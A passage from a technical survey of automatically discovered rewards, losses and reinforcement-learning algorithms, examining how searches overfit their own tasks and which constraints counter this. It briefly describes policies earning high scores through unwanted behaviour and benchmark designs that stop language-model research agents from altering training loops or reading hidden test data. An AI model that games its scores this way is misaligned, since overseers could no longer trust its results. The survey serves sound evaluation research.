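They then ran an outer loop over reward-search methods to find a better one. Starting from RDA, which ranks rewards using a model that judges images of the trained policy's behaviour, they tried 24 configurations on four tasks. The last, ERA-U, raised the success rate by 0.21 over RDA. A second version, ERA-S, ranks rewards by the benchmark's own reward instead. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second across all 21 tasks, and the order was the same on the tasks not used in development, so the gains carried over to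 new tasks.

The scores come from policies trained during the search, and the paper gives no separate results for retraining the winning rewards from scratch. This matters most for RDA, ERA-U and ERA-S, which start each new policy from the best one found so far. A reward in the fifth round may therefore score well because it improves an already competent policy. Such a reward can fail with an untrained policy, as it did for McKinney and colleagues' running robot. BIRD includes no test with another learner, another simulator or a real robot.

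The researchers used a modest learning algorithm on two of the benchmarks because a stronger one solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward. As in Sorg and colleagues' planning experiments, a reward's advantage can disappear when the agent can do well without it.

The rewards also did not get closer to the benchmarks' own rewards over successive rounds. The researchers measured closeness with a distance that is zero when two rewards lead to the same best policies. On one set of ten tasks, rewards from four methods started much closer to the benchmark's reward than random rewards were, but their average distance rose slightly over five rounds. A smaller distance did not predict a higher score. Later rounds may therefore be adjusting the reward to help this learner rather than describing the task more accurately.

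### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Some of BIRD's highest scores went to unwanted behaviour. Two of the researchers rated 67 clips from two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl. Nine of the clips earned over 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot scratching a patient's arm scored well while pressing with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

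For the humanoid, the problem was in the outer score. Two hand-written controllers that used no learned reward earned similar rewards by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. Retraining with new seeds would therefore not reveal the problem.

Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, added video to the loop to catch such behaviour. They describe a simulated quadruped that was supposed to trot but pulled itself along with its front legs, dragging its hind legs. Their method trains a new policy for each reward, and a video-language model compares recordings of the policy with the requested movement. Other language models use this comparison to decide which earlier reward to revise and how.

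On a canter, ROOT scored 70.5% on a measure based on the robot's footfalls, compared with 0.8% for Eureka. Another method, LAPP, scored 70.8% without video. On a trot, ROOT scored 86.8% and Eureka 79.6%. The scores come from the simulator's data and do not depend on the video model's output. Sadikoglu and colleagues also ran a trot policy on a physical Unitree Go2, a newer robot of the same kind as the one in DrEureka.

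Video can reveal a dragging hip, but not how hard a robot is pressing. In BIRD, human ratings of task success had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark on simple arm tasks, but only 0.36 on tasks where robots assisted patients. A language model judging the recordings was least accurate on the highest-scoring policies, where distinguishing good policies from better ones matters most for a search.

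### An agent that directs the search

In Eureka, a fixed rule determines what the language model receives and which reward it revises. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) gives more of this work to a language-model agent. Its system, ARBO, records every reward, score, training curve and error message. The agent searches this record with software tools, writes notes on what went wrong and produces the next batch of rewards. A separate program trains and scores the policies, so the agent can't alter the results, and another fixed rule determines when the agent refines the best reward and when it starts afresh.

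ARBO outperformed five earlier methods on Bi-DexHands, a set of ten simulated tasks for two robot hands. Each method could try 128 rewards per task. ARBO's best rewards averaged 92% success, compared with 79% for Eureka and 64% to 74% for the others. All the methods trained the same number of policies, but ARBO used more language-model computation than Eureka, reading about 177,000 tokens per reward compared with about 3,900.

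These scores also include some luck. The search trained one policy per reward, always with seed 0, scored it by its best result during training, and reported the highest score among up to 128 rewards. Since all the methods were scored this way, the luck affects their ranking less than their success rates. Li and colleagues retrained policies on the winning rewards with seeds 1 to 5, but they show only learning curves without final averages, so the 92% still comes from the search.

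They also tested ARBO on a simulated power grid, where the agent has to prevent blackouts over four weeks of recorded demand. Doing nothing scores 0, an immediate blackout scores −100, and ideal operation scores 100. ARBO scored 192.8% above the average of the other methods, but that percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. ARBO also completed the most scenarios. One other method completed a few, and the rest completed none.

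Li and colleagues describe the 16 scoring scenarios as held out, but the search ranked every reward by its results on them. The scenarios are therefore meta-training tasks for the reward, and running new seeds on them would not test whether the reward works with other patterns of demand.

Each grid policy trained for only 10,240 steps, little more than the 8,064 steps in one four-week scenario. The search therefore selected rewards for agents with little experience, and the winning reward may not be the best one for longer training. Li and colleagues used the same learning algorithm and simulator throughout and did not test the reward on a real grid.

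## Loss functions written by automated research agents

An automated research agent is a language model that can edit files and run experiments. It can use up its test data, as ARBO's search did with the power-grid scenarios. Goldie and colleagues built DiscoGen to prevent this. It generates research problems for agents, then tests the finished algorithms on datasets the agents never had access to.

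### What the research agent can change

Each DiscoGen task belongs to one of 14 areas of machine learning, such as image classification or language modelling. Every area has a working training program divided into modules, including the loss, the optimiser and the network. A configuration file lists the modules that the research agent may rewrite, the datasets for its experiments and the datasets for the final test.

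In one DiscoGen example, the research agent writes a loss and a network for reinforcement learning, while the optimiser and training loop stay fixed. The agent can run experiments on Ant, a four-legged robot, and Freeway, a simplified Atari game. DiscoGen then uses the finished code to train new policies on Pusher, a robot arm, and Craftax, a survival game.

DiscoGen creates the meta-test program only after the research agent has finished, so the agent can't look up the hidden datasets. It also restores the fixed modules first, which stops the agent from raising its score by altering the training loop.

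DiscoGen can generate about 99 billion tasks, but most of them are rearrangements of the same parts. For an area with m modules and d datasets, the number of combinations is

(2^m − 1)(3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1).

Each combination pairs a choice of at least one module to rewrite with an assignment of every dataset to meta-training, meta-test or neither. Meta-training and meta-test must each get at least one dataset. Image classification has four modules and nine datasets, which gives 279,900 combinations. Options for scoring and starting code multiply this by six, to about 1.7 million tasks. The 14 areas have 60 modules and 97 datasets in total, but multi-agent reinforcement learning alone accounts for 98% of the tasks, so Goldie and colleagues recommend sampling the areas evenly.

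### Why an ordinary test split is not enough

Earlier benchmarks for research agents usually score an algorithm on the test split of the dataset it was developed on. The trained model has never seen the examples in that split, so the score measures how well the model generalises to new examples, but not whether the loss generalises to new datasets.

Suppose a research agent tries 50 losses on CIFAR-10 and keeps the one whose classifier does best on the test images. The agent has selected a loss for small photographs in ten classes, and more CIFAR-10 images cannot show whether that loss works on other kinds of data. Testing on CIFAR-10 would not have revealed, for example, that one of the ML³ losses failed on CIFAR-100. The agent also receives a score after each attempt, so the winning loss's lead may be partly due to luck on those test images.

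Testing on hidden datasets reveals both problems, but it covers only some of the conditions that can change. In a task where the research agent writes only the loss, the network and optimiser are the same in meta-training and meta-test, so the result doesn't show whether the loss would work with a different network or optimiser. A language model may also guess which datasets are likely to be hidden, since CIFAR-100 is an obvious companion to CIFAR-10. Goldie and colleagues plan a private version with datasets they have not named publicly.

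### Results on DiscoBench

DiscoBench is a fixed set of DiscoGen tasks for comparing research agents. For each area, it has one task per module and one in which the agent must write every module. Goldie and colleagues tested three open language models, all released in 2025, so the results don't show how newer models would do. Each model made three attempts at each task, starting from empty modules, with up to 24 hours per attempt.

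The results are Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If one contestant's rating is L points above another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−L/400)).

The baseline is the standard code for each area, which a research agent could always have reproduced. The table shows the baseline's lead over each model on the full benchmark.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Baseline's lead in meta-training | Baseline's lead in meta-test |
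|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 65.7% | 98 | 146 |
| Devstral2 | 52.4% | 181 | 216 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 237 | 213 |

The baseline would be expected to beat DeepSeek-v3.2 in 64% of comparisons on the meta-training datasets and 70% on the hidden datasets. Goldie and colleagues interpret the baseline's larger leads on the hidden datasets as signs of meta-overfitting.

The evidence is weak. The baseline's lead over GPT-OSS 120B shrank, and each rating has a 95% interval of roughly 20 points either way, so only the change for DeepSeek-v3.2 stands out from the uncertainty. The two sets of ratings also use separate scales. The four ratings on each scale average 1,000, so one contestant's rating can rise because the others did worse. GPT-OSS 120B's rating may have risen this way, without its code working any better on new data.

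Other differences between the two sets of datasets could have changed the leads. Goldie and colleagues reserved the slowest datasets for meta-test to save computation, so those datasets may involve harder problems or longer training. The baselines may also have an advantage on the hidden datasets, because people developed methods such as PPO over years of testing on many of the same kinds of task.

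Many attempts produced no usable algorithm. On tasks where the agent had to write every module, success rates ranged from 18% to 41%. Some failures were syntax errors, but often the agent had fitted the code to the shape of the meta-training data. A loss that assumes ten classes, for example, may crash on a dataset with 100. This is an extreme form of meta-overfitting, and an average over working code would not include it. The Elo ratings partly include it, because a model with more successful attempts at a task outranks one with fewer. That rule doesn't apply in comparisons with the baseline, so the ratings combine how often the code works with how well it works.

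Goldie and colleagues also reran the single-module tasks until each model had three successes, leaving out a few that were too difficult. The baseline still had the highest rating, so failed attempts don't fully explain its lead. Individual algorithms sometimes beat it, and the researchers present two as new, but they chose those two by hand.

Starting from working code made the tasks much easier. On a set of quick tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2 succeeded in 92.4% of attempts when the modules already contained the baseline and in 75.4% when they were empty. The resulting algorithms often stayed close to the baseline, so part of the higher success rate came from making smaller changes.

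### Tuning the research agent's instructions

A research agent's prompt can be overfitted too. Goldie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the instructions for an agent based on DeepSeek-v3.2. After each attempt at a DiscoGen task, Claude used the results to revise the prompt and improve the meta-test score. This adds a third loop around the other two, with the meta-test datasets as its training data. The test of generalization was therefore DiscoBench, on tasks that the prompt search had not used.

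Every search consisted of 30 revisions, but the number of different tasks ranged from one, repeated 30 times, to 30. This changed the variety of the feedback while keeping the amount the same. Some areas of machine learning were left out of the search altogether.

| Tasks used to tune the prompt | Meta-training Elo, familiar areas | Meta-test Elo, familiar areas | Meta-test Elo, new areas |
|---|---|---|---|
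| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1024 |

Meta-test ratings rose with the number of tasks, but meta-training ratings did not. Choosing a prompt by its meta-training rating would have selected the one tuned on five tasks, which was rated 89 points below the 30-task prompt on hidden datasets. With that gap, the 30-task prompt would be expected to win about 63% of comparisons between the two.

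In the familiar areas, only the 30-task prompt was clearly better than the others, because the intervals for one, five and ten tasks overlap. In the new areas, even the intervals for one and 30 tasks overlap slightly. The intervals come from resampling the benchmark results, so they don't include how much the prompt would vary if the search were repeated. The prompts' wording does fit the trend. Prompts tuned on few tasks mostly covered details of those tasks, while those tuned on many contained more general advice about machine learning.

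### An imitation reward found on one game

DiscoGen's research agents can rewrite large parts of a training program. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the much smaller task of finding a function of a single number.

In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's recorded behaviour instead of a task reward. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's actions from the expert's. For each situation and action, it estimates

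x = log(how often the expert does this / how often the agent does this).

A reward-assignment function turns x into the agent's reward. GAIL, a standard method, uses log(1 + e^x), and AIRL uses x itself. The search began with these and two other hand-designed functions. GPT-4.1-mini repeatedly combined pairs of functions into new ones, and each new function trained an agent on a single game, the MinAtar version of Space Invaders. The outer score measured how closely the trained agent's behaviour matched the expert's. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best function was

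r(x) = 0.5 × σ(x) × [tanh(x) + 1], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

This is the product of two S-shaped curves, σ(x) and σ(2x), because 0.5 × [tanh(x) + 1] equals σ(2x). Chirra and colleagues call the resulting method DAIL.

| x | GAIL's reward | DAIL's reward |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.127 | 0.002 |
| −1 | 0.313 | 0.032 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 1.313 | 0.644 |
| 2 | 2.127 | 0.865 |

At x = −2, the expert takes the action about a seventh as often as the agent does. Chirra and colleagues found this ratio typical of nearly random behaviour. GAIL's reward at x = −2 is still 18% of its reward at x = 0, while DAIL's is less than 1%. Chirra and colleagues believe the lower reward makes DAIL's training signal less noisy.

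On Space Invaders, the game used for the search, DAIL matched the expert more closely than GAIL did and earned 12.5% more. On two other MinAtar games, Asterix and Breakout, it significantly outperformed all four hand-designed functions. On five simulated robots it had the best average, although its median was slightly below AIRL's. A second search on Space Invaders found functions of much the same shape, and a search on Breakout found DAIL's function among its best five, so the shape is unlikely to be an accident of one search or one game. DAIL probably transfers well partly because x has the same meaning in every environment, which leaves little room for the function to encode anything specific to Space Invaders.

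There is less evidence that DAIL works with other learners. When Chirra and colleagues replaced PPO with A2C, DAIL still beat GAIL, but they tested this only on Space Invaders. They also changed the regularisation, which keeps the discriminator from fitting its data too closely. The table shows DAIL's score followed by GAIL's, on a scale where random play is 0 and the expert is 1.

| Regularisation | Space Invaders (search game) | Asterix | Breakout |
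|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty (used in the search) | 0.90, 0.81 | 0.66, 0.52 | 1.01, 0.85 |
| None | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.88, 1.18 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| Weight decay | 0.81, 0.34 | 1.33, 1.44 | 0.74, 0.52 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.80, 0.81 | 0.12, 0.48 | 0.91, 0.89 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.70, 0.42 | 0.92, 0.22 | 0.77, 0.33 |

Averaged over the three games, DAIL wins with three of the five settings. On Asterix it wins with only two, including the setting used in the search. Different regularisation may shift the discriminator's values of x to a part of the curve where DAIL's reward hardly changes.

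Giving GAIL better settings removes much of DAIL's advantage. On the two new games, DAIL leads GAIL by an average of 0.15 with the gradient penalty. Both methods do best on those games with weight decay, where DAIL averages 1.04 and GAIL averages 0.98, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

The tests also left out tasks that the expert finishes quickly, such as reaching a goal. These would be a harder test for DAIL because its reward is never negative, so an agent can always collect more by making an episode last longer. That incentive suits Asterix and Breakout, where good players survive, and it makes no difference for the robots, whose episodes had a fixed length. GAIL's reward has the same property.

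### Complete training rules

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) searched over whole training procedures. They adapted REvolve, the population-based method that did best in BIRD's comparison of reward searches. They had language models write complete update rules and instructed them to avoid standard methods such as Q-learning and actor-critic algorithms.

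The search trained every candidate on five tasks with five seeds each. The final algorithms came from two searches with GPT-5.2, because algorithms from Claude 4.5 Opus scored much lower. CG-FPD learns a model of its environment, plans a few steps ahead and trains the policy to copy the first action of the plan. DF-CWP-CP also learns a model, but adjusts the policy by differentiating through short predicted sequences, with less weight on uncertain predictions.

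Sygkounas and colleagues compared the two rules with PPO, A2C, DQN and SAC on the search tasks and five others. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Task | In the search? | PPO | Best of the four baselines | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Yes | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | Yes | 246.6 | 250.1 | 241.2 | 260.6 |
| MountainCar | Yes | −128.1 | −128.1 | −105.8 | −108.7 |
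| Acrobot | Yes | −63.5 | −61.9 | −90.6 | −78.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 1,579 | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Reacher | No | −3.15 | −2.05 | −2.67 | −5.43 |
| Swimmer | No | 95 | 95 | 248 | 220 |
| Inverted Pendulum | No | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | No | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | No | −25.5 | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

CG-FPD had two wins, two losses and a tie against PPO on the search tasks, and the same record on the new tasks. DF-CWP-CP went from three wins and one loss on the search tasks to one win and three losses on the new ones. Five tasks are too few to establish that one rule transfers better than the other. The results still differed sharply between the two legged robots. Both rules beat PPO on HalfCheetah but scored at most about half as much as PPO on Walker2d.

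The five new tasks were not a clean test either, because the rules' constants were apparently tuned on them, although the code was written without them. After the search, Sygkounas and colleagues tuned these constants by scoring the settings separately on each environment, and they report the best results after tuning. The paper describes no similar tuning for the baselines.

The outer score may also have favoured unstable rules. It used the best policy from any point in training, so a rule's score did not fall if its policy later got worse. Agents trained with the two evolved rules often got worse after reaching their peak. When Sygkounas and colleagues added a learned estimate of long-term value to CG-FPD, results varied less between seeds on all three tasks they report, but the peaks were lower. On Lunar Lander, the average peak fell from 241 to 195. A search that scores only peaks would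 reject this change, even if the user needed consistent results across training runs.

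## Constraints and penalties proposed against meta-overfitting

The language models in Sygkounas and colleagues' search could write almost any training rule. A search with fewer options has fewer ways to fit its own tasks, although it may also miss the best rules. Most of the remedies so far either averaged several reward models or changed what the search trains on, for example by using randomised physics, harder levels or longer runs. Researchers have also restricted the objective and how the search selects it.

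### Losses with a guarantee of improvement

PPO makes good actions more likely but limits how far the policy can move in one update. Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, kept this structure and searched for a better limit. For each action, let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Let A, the advantage, be how much more return the action brings than the old policy's average. The agent chooses the new policy that maximises

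E[ρA − f(ρ, A)],

where the average is over actions drawn from the old policy. The average of f is the drift, a penalty for moving away from the old policy. It must meet two conditions:

- It is never negative, and it is zero if the policy does not change.
- Its gradient is zero at the unchanged policy.

*Mirror Learning* (2022) provides the theory behind these conditions. When they hold, the return never falls from one update to the next and approaches the best possible return as updates continue.

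An unchanged policy scores zero, because its average advantage over itself and its drift are both zero. The best new policy must therefore score at least zero, and since the drift can't be negative, its average advantage can't be negative either, which gives the first result. The second condition stops the penalty from outweighing small improvements and trapping the agent at a poor policy.

This restriction addresses changes of task, since its guarantee does not depend on which environment the search used. But the guarantee assumes exact advantages, an exact maximum at every update and unlimited training. A real agent estimates advantages from samples and takes a few gradient steps at each update. The guarantee also doesn't cover how quickly agents learn. Lu and colleagues' search compared agents after a fixed number of updates, so it could still overfit to learning speed.

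Lu and colleagues built the conditions into the network that computes f. All its inputs are zero when ρ = 1, it has no constant terms, and a final step turns negative outputs into zero. When Jackson and colleagues later added training progress as an input, they kept the guarantee by multiplying every input by 1 − ρ or log ρ. The search can change only this penalty, so it can't discover new kinds of prediction the way LPG did.

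### From one robot to a two-line formula

The learned penalty, LPO, came from a search in a single environment, Ant. The search ran 672 rounds of 32 candidates, or about 21,500 training runs of 30 million steps each. LPO then beat PPO on most of the simulated robots tested, with ten seeds on each. Lu and colleagues kept the settings that others had chosen for PPO on each robot, including different training lengths, so the learned penalty transferred across some changes to the learner and horizon as well as the task. They report learning curves but no overall figure for the gain.

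The guarantee can't be the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues also learned a penalty from scratch, under the same conditions but on several environments. This version, LPO-Zero, did much worse than LPO, which started close to PPO's penalty. LPO-Zero may have needed a longer search, and its network was different, but the comparison suggests that starting from a good hand-written method mattered a great deal.

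Lu and colleagues then studied LPO's network and wrote a formula with its two main features. In Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO), the penalty is

f = max(0, x − c tanh(x/c)),

with x = (ρ − 1)A and c = 2 for a positive advantage, and x = A log ρ and c = 0.6 for a negative one. Near x = 0 the penalty is about x³/(3c²), which is flat enough to meet the second condition.

For an action with an advantage of 1, doubling its probability adds 2 tanh(0.5), or about 0.92, to the DPO objective, but only 0.2 to the PPO objective with its common limit of 20%. For an advantage of −1, DPO pushes the action's probability down to about 56% of its old value, and back up if it falls further. Agents therefore keep trying actions that look poor at first.

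DPO matched LPO on the robots and outperformed PPO. A formula with two constants can encode few details specific to Ant, and penalties learned on other robots had broadly similar features. The formula omits some sharp spikes in LPO's gradients, but Lu and colleagues found that adding them did not help. They warn that the method may still have overfitted to the particular implementation of PPO on which LPO was built.

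### When simplicity helped and when it didn't

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* tested whether any learned objective would transfer better as a short formula, as DPO's success might suggest. The five learned components it tested were LPO's penalty, LPG and three learned optimisers. One optimiser used only basic gradient information, while the other two, both versions of OPEN, also used features such as training progress and inactive neurons.

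The researchers first trained a neural network for each component, except for one pretrained version of OPEN. They then distilled each network by training another, either the same size or with layers half as wide, to reproduce its outputs. For symbolic distillation, an evolutionary program searched for a formula that reproduced the outputs. Separately, the language model o3-mini wrote new algorithms in code, starting from a hand-written one.

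Most searches used either Ant or four MinAtar games, and the tests included other robots, Cartpole and the survival game Craftax-Classic. LPG was trained on grid worlds and then transferred to MinAtar.

| Component | Distilled network | Symbolic formula | Language-model code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO's penalty | Often slightly better on new tasks | Similar to the network | Worst on search tasks, best on new ones |
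| Basic optimiser | Could not repair a failed original | Weak, with numerical failures | Best on both |
| OPEN without memory | Same size sometimes helped, smaller could hurt | Failed | Failed |
| LPG | Higher average on new tasks | Not tried | Not tried |
| OPEN with memory | Poor | Not tried | Better than the original on new tasks |

Symbolic formulas did not consistently generalise better, contrary to what Raymond and colleagues had suggested for learned losses. With many inputs, the program often produced almost constant formulas. Copying the network may also be a problem in itself, because the researchers chose the formula that reproduced the network most accurately, and an accurate copy of an overfitted network is overfitted too. Lu and colleagues had instead decided which features of LPO to keep.

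The language model's best algorithms often stayed close to their starting point. Its penalties resembled PPO's, and its replacement for OPEN with memory was very similar to Adam. This supports the idea that staying close to a well-tested method helps transfer more than brevity does. But the language model's optimisers also used learning rates tuned separately for each test environment, which gave them information the neural networks lacked.

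Language-model search took little compute because it evaluated only tens of algorithms, but it needed a good algorithm to start from. Distillation required no further training of agents. The comparison used only one search per component and setting, so some differences between methods may be due to chance.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A comparable restriction for rewards is potential-based shaping. It gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

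γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Over T steps, the discounted sum of these bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero when an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, the last term also goes to zero as T grows, if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The agent's choices can't affect Φ(s₀), so the bonus changes every policy's return from a given start state by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank.

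A search restricted to potential functions can't find a reward that teaches agents to prefer a dead end forever. This addresses changes of task and, for agents that can eventually find the best policy, changes of learner, but it doesn't stop the search from overfitting to how fast agents learn.

Q-learning shows why. With shaping, it corrects its estimate Q′(s, a) in proportion to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a).

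If Q(s, a) = Q′(s, a) + Φ(s), the correction with shaping equals r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), the correction without shaping. Adding Φ(s) to every action's value doesn't change which action is chosen. Shaping is therefore equivalent to starting Q-learning with Φ(s) as the initial value of each action in state s.

If every search grid has its goal in the upper right, the search will favour high guesses there. An agent on a grid with the goal in the lower left then has to unlearn those guesses. With a learning rate of 0.1, removing 90% of the error in a single value takes 22 updates, even if the agent gets the correct target each time. An agent with a short training horizon may do worse than it would without shaping.

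The guarantee also fails for agents that can't see far enough ahead. In the earlier maze, one path reaches food after three steps east, and the other goes one step north, then ten steps east to a dead end. Suppose the potential is 0.3 for every step taken east, both paths end the episode, and later rewards count in full. The table shows how often agents choose the food.

| Steps of look-ahead | No bonus | Fixed bonus of 0.3 | Potential-based bonus |
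|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 or 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 to 7 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 8 to 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 or more | 100% | 0% | 100% |

An agent that looks five steps ahead counts four bonuses on the path to the dead end, worth 1.2 in total, but not the later negative bonus that cancels them. The food path is worth 1, so the dead end looks better to this agent. Potential-based shaping corrects the problem with the fixed bonus for the most far-sighted agents but makes it worse for some with less foresight.

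Sorg's experiment with worms and fish gives an idea of what is lost by allowing only potential-based shaping. In a task without an end, adding a constant to every reward is a simple case of such shaping, with the same potential everywhere. Even the best constant left his agents slower to take up fishing than the unrestricted reward did. A more varied potential might have done better. But no potential could produce his best reward for medium-length lives, which punished eating fish. That punishment reverses which behaviour is best in the long run, and potential-based shaping cannot do that.

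### Treating a designed reward as evidence

Inverse reward design puts the restriction on how an agent interprets a reward outside the environment it was designed for. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a designed reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Their model is

P(designed reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return),

where the true return is the average result of the behaviour that the designed reward produces in the design environment. A larger β assumes a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

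Suppose a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt and assigns no penalty to lava, which never appears in the tests. The true penalty for lava might be 0 or 10, and the robot initially assigns both values equal probability. Since no tested route crossed lava, the designed reward fits both values equally well, and their probabilities stay equal. In a new place, a short route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while a safe route takes eight steps. If each step adds a penalty of 1, the short route's total penalty is either 4 or 14, and the safe route's is 8. An agent that compares worst cases therefore takes the safe route.

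Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this method on maps where lava covered 5% of the squares, after designing the reward on maps with none. In simple versions, the agent reliably avoided lava that an agent following the reward literally would cross. It also coped with two sensors that had always agreed during design but disagreed about lava. Avoiding lava was much harder when a classifier had already labelled each square as one of the familiar types of ground.

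This caution also makes the agent avoid unfamiliar things that might be good. The calculations require repeated planning, and the tests used only small maps and rewards that were weighted sums of features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used preset or randomly chosen rewards, not rewards found by an outer loop.

Applying the method to a learned reward would also require an accurate model of the inner learner. If the model assumed near-perfect planning, Sorg's reward for medium-length lives would wrongly imply that the designer disliked fish. A search has an advantage over a human designer here because it can record exactly which tasks and learner it used.

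### Penalising memorised tasks

*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proposed an information penalty for systems that adapt to new tasks from a few examples. In one experiment, each task was to predict how far an object had turned from its standard position. A network could infer that position from the task's examples, but it could also memorise it for each of the 50 training objects. A network that memorised the positions could do the training tasks without using the examples, but it failed on the 15 new objects.

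Models that memorised the objects had lower training error than those that learned to use the examples, so selecting by the outer score would have favoured the wrong models.

To discourage memorisation, Yin and colleagues replace each affected weight with a normal distribution that has mean μ and standard deviation σ. They add to the training loss a multiple β of

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

for each weight. This penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 2.3 when μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, so storing a precise value is expensive. The penalty applies only to weights that do not adapt to the task's examples.

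The table shows the squared error on the new objects for MAML and for CNP, which trains a network to summarise a task's examples and make predictions from the summary.

| Method | Original | With information penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| CNP | 8.48 | 2.89 |

Ordinary weight decay reduced CNP's error only to 6.86. The information penalty needs careful tuning because a small β allows memorisation and a large one prevents the network from storing useful knowledge. Yin and colleagues chose β using a separate set of validation tasks.

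They also prove a bound on the error for new tasks from the same distribution. It adds to the average training error the term

(√(1/(2(K − 1))) + √(1/(2(n − 1)))) × √(I + ln(n(K + 1)/δ)),

where n is the number of tasks, K is the number of validation examples per task, I is the total information penalty before multiplying by β, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. With 50 tasks, ten examples per task and δ = 0.05, this term is about 1.03 even when I is zero. Since the error can't exceed 1 on the scale of the bound, the result supports penalising information but guarantees nothing at this size.

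Yin and colleagues tested the penalty on MAML and CNP, neither of which learns a loss or reward. A learned objective that never receives the observations has less opportunity to memorise tasks. The penalty might be more useful for an objective that does receive them, such as a reward network that can learn where the goals usually are, but it could also remove general knowledge that helps new agents explore.

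### Turning one task into several

*Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) makes memorisation harder by turning each training task into several. In the object experiment, for example, one could add the same random angle to every answer in a task. The network could then no longer infer the answer from the image alone, so it would have to use the examples.

*Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (2020) distinguishes memorisation from learner overfitting, in which a system adapts properly to its training tasks but not to new ones. A bonus for moving up and right is closer to learner overfitting, because the agent still learns from experience but the bonus misdirects that learning. Rotating each grid by 90, 180 and 270 degrees would put the goal in every corner and remove the bonus's average advantage.

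Both papers present augmentation methods for systems that adapt from a few examples, so their results are indirect evidence about learned objectives. The random starting rotation of Houthooft and colleagues' ant may have had a similar effect on their learned loss, although they did not test the loss without it. Augmentation is easy when a simple transformation is available, but it covers only the changes the designer thinks of. Rotating grids, for example, can't reveal whether a learned objective depends on the training horizon or the learning algorithm.

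### Selecting for performance and robustness separately

A single outer score can rise with performance even as robustness falls. *Evolving Pareto-Optimal Actor-Critic Algorithms for Generalizability and Stability* (Garau-Luis, Miao and colleagues, 2022) presents MetaPG, a method that scores the two separately. MetaPG evolves loss formulas starting from Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a hand-designed algorithm that encourages varied actions as well as high returns.

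In Cartpole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. MetaPG trained each agent with a one-metre pole, then scored it both with that pole and across poles from 0.1 to 3 metres, without further training. Each score was the mean over seeds minus the standard deviation, which penalised formulas whose results varied between seeds. MetaPG discarded a formula if another was better on one score and at least as good on the other.

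| Loss formula | Performance with the training pole | Performance across poles |
|---|---|---|
| Best performer | 0.868 | 0.459 |
| Compromise | 0.852 | 0.514 |
| Best generaliser | 0.756 | 0.551 |
| Original SAC | 0.836 | 0.460 |
| SAC tuned for performance | 0.864 | 0.312 |
| SAC tuned across poles | 0.833 | 0.478 |

Choosing a formula by performance alone would not have improved scores across poles. The formula that generalised best scored 20% higher across poles than the original SAC, but only 15% higher than SAC tuned for generalisation, and it performed worse with the training pole. Garau-Luis and colleagues re-evaluated all the evolved formulas on ten fresh seeds before choosing these three. This reduces how much of the gain is due to luck, but the scores still come from the seeds used for the final choice.

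Since the other poles were part of the search, they don't test transfer to a new task. A stronger test used two simulated robots, Ant and Humanoid, with changes in friction, mass and motor force. On a further set of seeds, a formula evolved on Ant beat tuned SAC on that robot by 15% in performance and 10% in robustness. A formula evolved on Humanoid scored 17% below SAC in performance and 13% below in robustness when tested on Ant. Garau-Luis and colleagues call this loss slight, and the Humanoid search evaluated only a quarter as many formulas as the Ant search. Even so, selecting for robustness to changes in one robot did not produce a formula that beat SAC on another.

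The gains may also depend on training length. The algorithm that generalised best on Cartpole limits the size of the loss, which Garau-Luis and colleagues say works like stopping training early when the number of episodes is fixed. A longer run could weaken that effect. The robot searches ran for four days on 100 specialised processors.

### Stopping the search on held-out tasks

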